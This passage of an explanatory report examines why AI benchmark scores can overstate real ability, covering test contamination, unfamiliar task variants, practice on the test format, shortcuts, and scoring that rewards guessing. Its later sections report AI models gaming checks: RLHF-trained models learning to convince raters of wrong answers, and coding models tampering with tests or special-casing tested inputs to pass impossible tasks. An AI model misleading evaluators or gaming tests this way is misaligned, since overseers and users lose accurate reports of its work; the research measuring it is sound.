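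That dose is realistic for each item but may not be for the whole mixture, in which one example in twenty came from a single benchmark's puzzles. The search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as common in training data as Python exercises are. Olmo 3's result is also less reliable than the other two. After five passes, its clean and contaminated versions did equally well on the held-out items, and part of the later gap came from the clean version's drop from 57.4% to 51.0%.

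Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it reaches the held-out items of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. They acknowledge that their evidence for a lack of gains on related benchmarks is weak. The control for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. A model's reasoning could improve considerably without raising its score on a test that hard. The control for the ZebraLogic puzzles was a school science test, which is not closely related to them. The gain did carry over when the control was closely related. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7.2 points on held-out MBPP exercises and by 11.7 points on HumanEval. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy.

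The Python result suggests that models learn some ordinary skill from duplicates. Whether this improvement biases the score depends on the tasks the score is meant to predict. If those are short Python exercises, a model that has practised many of them really is better at them. But the same improvement could mislead someone who uses the MBPP score to judge how the model will handle unfamiliar programming problems.

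### How long contamination lasts

A model may not retain a test question that appeared in its training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data a known number of times, and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on held-out ones. The "Chinchilla" rule of thumb recommends training on about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter. For a model with 774 million parameters trained on the recommended amount, four repetitions of each question raised accuracy from about 49% to 65%. But for a model with 124 million parameters trained on 15 times the recommended amount, even 12 repetitions made no detectable difference.

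The models were forgetting the test questions. In one run, the team inserted questions up to 144 times during a short period early in training, and the advantage disappeared after the model had trained on five times the recommended amount of further text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, though a significant effect remained at 144 repetitions, which the paper tentatively attributes to differences between the groups of questions. Bordt and colleagues also showed a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, four benchmarks four times each. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

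Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, partly explains this forgetting. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by (1 − γλ). With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, that factor is 0.99997, and about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this in the small models. From the published settings of larger models, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because early data also influence what a model learns later.

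Forgetting leaked questions depends on training with fresh text. When the team trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the leaked questions levelled off above zero. Questions spread evenly through training also had a more lasting effect than questions bunched at the beginning or the end.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of even spacing in a larger experiment on machine translation. About 10% of their test examples were already in their training data, which came from public sources, so they removed those examples from the tests. They then trained clean models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and continued training copies with test sentences mixed in. Inserting sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely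 a translation matches a reference, and the smaller model's by up to about 9. Inserting only the original sentences or only the translations had little consistent effect. Very little of the gain came from better translation, because the models improved by up to 26 points less on the following year's test, which had not leaked.

On average, the inflation was 2.5 times as large in the bigger model. Contamination may get worse with scale, but the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of data per parameter. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 40 per parameter for the larger and over 300 for the smaller. Evidence from Bordt and colleagues suggests that the smaller model would have forgotten more for that reason alone.

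HumanEval clearly did not fade from the ERNIE and MiMo models. Leaks are most likely to last when copies recur throughout training or appear so late that little new text follows them. Anand found most of the MATH-500 text in specialised mathematics data, which often come in the later stages of training. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3 were in its reinforcement learning, close to the end of training.

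## Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task

A benchmark can overstate a model's abilities even if none of its questions leaked into the training data. Most tasks come in many versions, and training data contain far more of some versions than of others. People who build benchmarks tend to use material that is easy to find, which is usually also the material models were trained on most.

Suppose a language model converts the dates in documents to a standard format. It succeeds on 95% of dates in common forms, such as "12 March 1926", and on 60% of dates in rare forms, such as "the eve of St Michael". Common forms make up 90% of the dates in a benchmark collected from the web, but only 50% of those in a county archive that wants to use the model.

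benchmark score = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

success rate in the archive = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The benchmark score is 14 points too high for the archive's purposes. If c and r are the success rates on common and rare forms, and b and w are the shares of common forms in the benchmark and the workplace, then

measurement bias = (b − w)(c − r)

The bias disappears if the two mixtures match, or if the model handles both kinds of date equally well. The bias can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model that succeeds on 88% of common forms and 80% of rare ones scores only 87.2% on the benchmark but gets 84% of the archive's dates right.

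An archivist who knows the local mixture can reweight the results, but the benchmark may contain too few rare items to give a precise estimate. If 100 of its 1,000 dates have rare forms, the 60% score on those dates has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The reweighted estimate then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for the original score.

Versions of a task can differ in wording, length, programming language or, for face photographs, skin type. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) examines wording. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding agents, takes its tasks from issues that programmers filed on GitHub. Developers write differently when they ask a chat assistant for help, and the paper argues that this mismatch makes agents look better at fixing bugs than they are in practice. It proposes rewriting the formal tasks to resemble the requests developers type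 to chat assistants.

### Why accuracy follows frequency

A language model is trained to lower its average prediction error over all the training text, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its quantity. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports 684,596 GitHub projects tagged as Python and 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. If the projects were of similar length and all were in the training data, a given improvement in predicting Python would lower the average error about 340 times as much as the same improvement in predicting Brainfuck. A model with limited parameters and training time will therefore learn Python much more thoroughly.

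Frequency also matters when a model knows the procedure fairly well, because training to predict text favours common text. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and its work on the letters favours the correct sentence over a rival by 20 to 1. If the two sentences are equally common in ordinary writing, the correct one gets a probability of 20/21, or 95%. If the rival is 50 times as common, the odds become 20 to 50, and the probability falls to 29%. Favouring common sentences helps a model predict ordinary text, where they are usually the right guess, but it causes errors when a task has an unlikely answer.

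McCoy and colleagues made this argument in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) and tested it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. One task was to decode messages in which each letter had been replaced by the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of them when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same. In 2024 the team repeated its tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text, and needed less reasoning to produce it.

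Researchers can vary the training data of a small model, but not of a commercial one. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) further trained a model with half a billion parameters on records of actions in artificial worlds, where fixed rules determine what each action does. The model predicted the outcome exactly on 98.7% of the test questions when the records covered five types of action, but on only 47.7% of the same questions when they covered 20. The questions concerned only the original five types, whose rules had not changed. Presumably each type got a smaller share of the training, and the model had more rules to keep apart.

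More varied examples of the same rules had the opposite effect. With the amount of training fixed, drawing the records from 1,600 source examples instead of 50 raised accuracy at choosing a permitted action from 39.0% to 61.8%. Long and colleagues also found that models trained on sequences of a single length did best on test sequences of about that length. A benchmark that used only sequences of the training length would therefore have overstated how well those models had learned the rules.

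### Changing the conventions

A counterfactual variant of a task keeps the general procedure but changes a convention that nearly all the training data follow. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on such variants of 11 tasks, including adding in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written as 10, and judging chess openings with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of the time had some success with the variants but did consistently worse than on the usual versions.

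Those models are long out of date, and newer tests of this kind use much harder tasks. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests coding agents on 89 altered tasks from DeepSWE. Shi (2026) explains that DeepSWE's 113 software engineering tasks are original, so an agent has no published solution to find. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match.

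*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a replication with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. With only 89 tasks, either drop could easily be off by a few points, and the difference between the two drops is too small to mean much.

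The paper interprets the drops as a sign of "benchmaxxing", its term for optimising towards a benchmark without training on the test items themselves. A developer might write similar exercises, tune the model to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. This may well be the cause, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Agents often fail DeepSWE tasks by a small margin. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), half of one model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the change they were meant to make. When missing one requirement means failure, an extra requirement can lower the score considerably. Suppose an agent meets each of ten requirements 98% of the time, independently, and so completes 82% of tasks. Adding an eleventh requirement that it overlooks one time in six lowers this to 68%. An agent with no special practice on the benchmark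 could therefore show the same drop.

### Rare programming languages

EsoLang-Bench keeps the problem the same but changes the programming language. Its 80 short problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Solutions must be written in five languages invented mostly for amusement: Whitespace, Befunge-98, Shakespeare, Brainfuck and Unlambda. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests.

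Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language but no tools of their own. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any of the rare languages was 11.2%, achieved in Befunge-98 by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. For that score, the model was allowed to see the results of running its code and revise it up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points. The website for an earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* said that code generation relies on memorised training data "rather than genuine programming reasoning".

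That conclusion did not hold up well. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested models as agents that could edit files, run programs without limit and keep their work from one problem to the next. Each agent had three chances to submit a solution and received only the number of hidden tests passed as feedback. The team left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved and the score its developer reported on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects.

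| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
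| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 had solved at most 2.5% of the problems in any of these four languages when it had one attempt and no examples. As an agent, it solved nearly all of them, so the earlier scores were a poor guide to what it could do with ordinary programming tools. A benchmark of familiar material can also miss large differences between agents. The six agents in the table are within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on the rare languages span 88.4 points. Kimi K2.5 scores less than 2 points below GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified but solves about a ninth as many problems in the rare languages.

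The strongest agents often avoided writing code in the rare language directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one Brainfuck program directly, and it failed the hidden tests. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program about 13 times as long, which passed. The Python code could name memory positions and reuse working parts, which is very hard in Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generating the code from JavaScript worked almost as well as generating it from Python.

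Familiarity still mattered, because the agents succeeded largely by converting an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. That is fine for someone who only needs a working Brainfuck program, but the lower scores are a better measure of whether a model can keep track of a long calculation in an unfamiliar notation. Even these scores, at about 35%, are far above the 2.5% from single attempts.

Weaker agents did not benefit from written advice about the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, but solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions to the test problems.

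### Unfamiliar, or simply harder?

A low score on a rare version of a task may have nothing to do with training data. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages they tested are hard by design, and a human programmer would also struggle to write Brainfuck. Their counts of GitHub projects only loosely fit the explanation that models do worse in languages they have seen less. Whitespace has 125 tagged projects and Befunge-98 has 86, but models without tools did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. With tools, Whitespace became the easiest of the four languages. Difficulty evidently depends on the language and the test conditions as well as on how much code the model has seen.

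MaxxBench would be more informative if it compared people's scores on the two versions, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because people have also practised the usual versions more. An accountant who makes mistakes in base 9 has spent a lifetime using base 10, so the mistakes don't show that base 9 is harder in itself. If people's scores fall as much as a model's, the altered task may be harder for everyone, or people may depend on practice as much as the model does.

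It is better to compare versions that differ in how often they appear in training data but would be equally hard for a newcomer. The cipher experiments come close to this. Decoding an unlikely sentence takes the same steps as decoding a likely one, although a person might also find the likely sentence easier to guess. A shift of 13 places, which people have long used to hide spoilers online, is no simpler a rule than a shift of 12, but GPT-4 was much better at it. Most altered software tasks are not matched so closely in difficulty to the originals. Researchers can also give a model practice on the altered version. If the gap then closes, lack of practice was probably a large part of the cause.

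A developer trying to improve the model needs to know why it does worse on rare date forms, because more training examples will help if the forms are unfamiliar but may not help if they are intrinsically difficult. For the archive, where half the dates have rare forms, the benchmark score is 14 points too high in either case.

### Practice on the kind of question

A model can also have too much practice on the kind of question in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, which means using any knowledge about the test's tasks during training, but not the test questions themselves. Developers have done this in several ways without breaking the usual rules. The developers of Qwen added instructions paired with answers to the data for the first stage of training, and those of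 StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data partly by comparing the benchmark results of different mixtures.

To find out how much such practice affects scores, the team tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report these methods, using the formula

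accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the computation used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. A model does no better than guessing until log C reaches a threshold c, after which accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation. θ was about 7 points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 19 points on the school word problems of GSM8K.

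The team then trained every model on the same material for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. The team also reproduced the original gap by training only some of the older models on this material, then removed it by training both sets of older models further.

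The gap on MMLU depended on the question format, so leaked questions could not easily explain it. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) usually score base models by comparing the probabilities they give to each possible answer, without showing them a list of options. Newer models had no advantage on these tests until the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice, like those in MMLU. A gap of similar size then appeared. The gap on MMLU disappeared when the team tested models without listing the options. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but the team found no evidence that they knew more.

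Equal practice also changed the models' rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. One model moved 21 places. Before practice, every Pythia model did no better than guessing, and the family looked far worse than the Qwen 1.5 models. Afterwards, the two families did about equally well relative to the computation used to train them.

Practice also shrank the apparent progress between older and newer models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy available at each level of training computation, before and after the newer models arrived. The area between the two curves was about six times smaller once all the models had practised. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models also appeared in much smaller ones. Older models originally began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, but after 64,000 practice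 questions the threshold was about 6 × 10²⁰, some 17 times lower. The smaller models' original scores had probably understated what they knew because the format was unfamiliar.

These results compare models by the computation used to train them, which is not what most users care about. Llama 3 8B roughly matches the much larger Llama 2 70B and is far cheaper to run. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. To apply the method to newer ones, an evaluator must be able to train them and have enough suitable practice material. The evaluator may be unable to match a developer's private collection of exercises.

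### When practice is preparation

Practice can make a system better at its job as well as better at the test. From the definition of measurement bias,

change in bias = gain on the benchmark − gain on the target tasks

Further training distorts measurement only to the extent that it improves performance more on the test than on the job. If training on common forms raises the date-reading model's success rate on them from 95% to 99%, its benchmark score rises by 3.6 points and its success rate in the archive by 2. The bias grows by 1.6 points, although the model still performs better in the archive. If training on rare forms instead raises its success rate on them from 60% to 80%, the benchmark score rises by only 2 points and the success rate in the archive by 10, so the bias falls from 14 points to 6.

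By this standard, the 7-point advantage on MMLU is mostly a distortion for anyone measuring a model's knowledge, because people rarely ask questions in a four-option multiple-choice format. The 19-point advantage on GSM8K is harder to judge, because a model that has practised arithmetic word problems can solve more of them, and a tutoring company would be right to prefer it. Giving each model equal practice removes this advantage. The resulting scores estimate how well each model could do after the same preparation, which is useful for choosing a base model to train further but not a finished product.

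Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training afterwards, and it became standard. The comparison works for rankings, since a race only has to show who is fastest. But users also want a benchmark to predict performance elsewhere, and a race at altitude does not show how fast any of the runners would be at sea level, even if they all had the same altitude training.

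*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts animal cognition tests for machines, notes that researchers who study animal minds consider an animal's previous training and familiarity with the equipment before crediting it with an ability. These researchers also use batteries of different tests, so that practice on one type of apparatus is less likely to explain the whole pattern of results.

Testing a model on several benchmarks gives some indication of whether its training was useful preparation. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* solved tasks on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon that it had previously failed. Its median number of steps also fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Before training, the model had often dropped a required constraint or tested its work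 too narrowly, habits an employer would want corrected. But the paper links the improvement in following requirements to training tasks whose requirements could be graded. The gains may be smaller when clients leave requirements unstated, as they often do.

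## What training rewards

Training improves whatever the objective function measures, and developers can rarely measure exactly what they want. They use stand-ins, such as the average error on labelled examples, the approval of human raters or the number of software tests passed. A hospital program may learn to predict the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they are. A system can often improve on a stand-in without improving on the tasks developers care about. Keeping the test items out of training doesn't expose this problem if the benchmark relies on the same stand-in, because the benchmark score then rises as the system improves on the stand-in.

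### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures well when they followed the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. It had learned a shortcut, a feature or tactic that earns a good score in training or testing but fails on the target tasks.

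At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data showed which rule the team had in mind. The usual penalty for classifiers, the logarithmic penalty, also does little to make a network learn a second rule once the first one works. Under this penalty, an example pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. If position alone brings p to 0.99, the push left for learning about shape is a fiftieth of what it was at p = 0.5.

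Photographs contain many similar shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, and some networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cows, and grass appears behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the other animals. A program that detects only grass will score 95% on held-out pictures from that collection. In a pasture where half the animals are cows and every animal stands on grass, it will be right only 50% of the time, so the score overstates its accuracy there by 45 points. A collection ten times larger with the same proportions would not fix this.

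Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the target tasks. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, and grass is good evidence for a program that sorts holiday photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks can acquire high-level abilities, and they note that a network's design can rule out particular shortcuts. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing systems on data that differ systematically from the training data, and crediting a high-level ability only when a shortcut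 can't adequately explain the result. Evaluators can test for a suspected shortcut by removing it and checking whether performance falls, a method similar to the test for an auxiliary demand.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models trained the same way can get the same score and still rely on different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model pretrained on many more images, varying only the last stage of training.

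They then tested the models on altered ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
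| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. On the pixelated pictures, accuracy ranged from about 15% to 25% within two standard deviations of the average. A developer could not have found the best model there by choosing the one with the highest ImageNet score, because accuracy on ordinary pictures had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered ones. The spread isn't always large enough to matter, though. On ObjectNet, the models' accuracy differed by only a fraction of a percentage point.

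Subtracting the average drop from every model's score would give the wrong score for the one model a buyer gets, because the drop varies between models. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation among ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics, which differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007, though with only 287 pictures from the new camera). For two of the models, the reliability of their stated probabilities was about the same on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

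Underspecification needs a different remedy from a shortcut that the data force on every accurate model. Some photographs of skin lesions, for instance, show ink marks that doctors drew around the lesions they thought cancerous. The marks carry information that may not be visible in the skin, so a model must use the ink to get the best possible score on these photographs, and the developer needs different ones. When training is underspecified, a model that behaves correctly may get the same test score as one that doesn't, and the developer can look for it with extra tests.

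### Answers that look right

Human judgement supplies much of the reward in the later training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, this training rewards both.

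*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two kinds of task with known correct answers. One 7-billion-parameter model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models in separate runs, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one that imitated votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed each problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

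Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In all three settings they approved more of the answers from after the training, but the models' accuracy hardly improved.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
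|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two answers to choose from. The evaluators hadn't reduced their effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Those programs, when faulty, were harder to read and could pass all of the evaluators' own tests, and the reading model had become better at inventing evidence for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

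A later attempt to reproduce part of this work failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment had made correct answers almost impossible to reward. The code cut the model's text to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that the shortened ones lacked the information needed for about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

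They then repeated the setting with the general reward model, but gave both programs the story and used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that could take in the whole text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story.

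The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in the programming experiment. Wen's team argues in a reply on the same page that many companies also shorten texts to save computation, and that real raters have no time to check a long document.

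The reward model in the reading experiment never sees the document, which is an extreme version of the problem raters have when they are short of time. The experiment shows that approval can rise with little gain in accuracy when the reward cannot depend on the truth. It is weak evidence of how large this gap is in ordinary training, and the programming result is somewhat stronger evidence. How much the gap distorts a benchmark also depends on how the benchmark marks answers. An answer key would have shown that these models had barely improved, while a leaderboard based on people's votes would have counted the 14.3-point rise in approval as progress.

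### When guessing pays

Most answer keys give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

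They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score from answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a threshold of 75% requires 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9.

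The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions in an exam of 100, with four options per question. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under the usual scoring, the second model ranks higher, with 70 points to 60. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it ranks lower, with 40 points to 60.

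Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests reward guessing. The first stage of training also produces errors. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model whose probabilities are well matched to those data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but not if that answer always scores zero.

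Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built a test that does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The test also reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

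hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partly correct or refusals. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had the joint highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Its main score was about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored zero and come fourth.

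Hallucination rates differed widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy of 39% but had a hallucination rate of 64%, so it answered about 39% of all the questions wrongly. That was some 10 percentage points fewer than GPT-5, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly.

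All these developers face much the same public benchmarks, so the usual scoring evidently doesn't force a model to guess. A model can also guess less without knowing less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

The firm's overall ranking also gives some weight to restraint. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the ranking score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, a model with an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 50% raises its expected score by answering one more question only if its answer has more than about a 59% chance of being correct.

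No single penalty suits every use. A wrong guess does little harm when someone wants ideas for a quiz team and can check them, but it may do great harm when a nurse asks about a dose. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much. Stating the threshold at least lets an evaluator test one model at several values of t and see whether it answers less often as t rises. Plain accuracy can also understate a model's competence if the model withholds answers that it would mostly have got right.

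### Passing the tests

Programming benchmarks grade a model's code with automatic tests instead of an answer key. Developers also use such tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, and a model can earn that reward without completing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of this kind of exploit from 0.6% to 13.9%.

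Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell an exploit from a proper solution. *ImpossibleBench* addresses this by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. Any program that passes has broken the instructions. The altered tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one SWE-bench version but only 2.9% in the corresponding LiveCodeBench version. Models tampered with the tests or wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

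Pass rates on impossible tasks depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In another LiveCodeBench version, GPT-5 passed 92% of these tasks under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and report any faulty test. The loosest instructions asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, though a model could do only one of these. But the rate was still above 85% when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests. The choice of instructions made no significant difference to scores on the original, possible tasks, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

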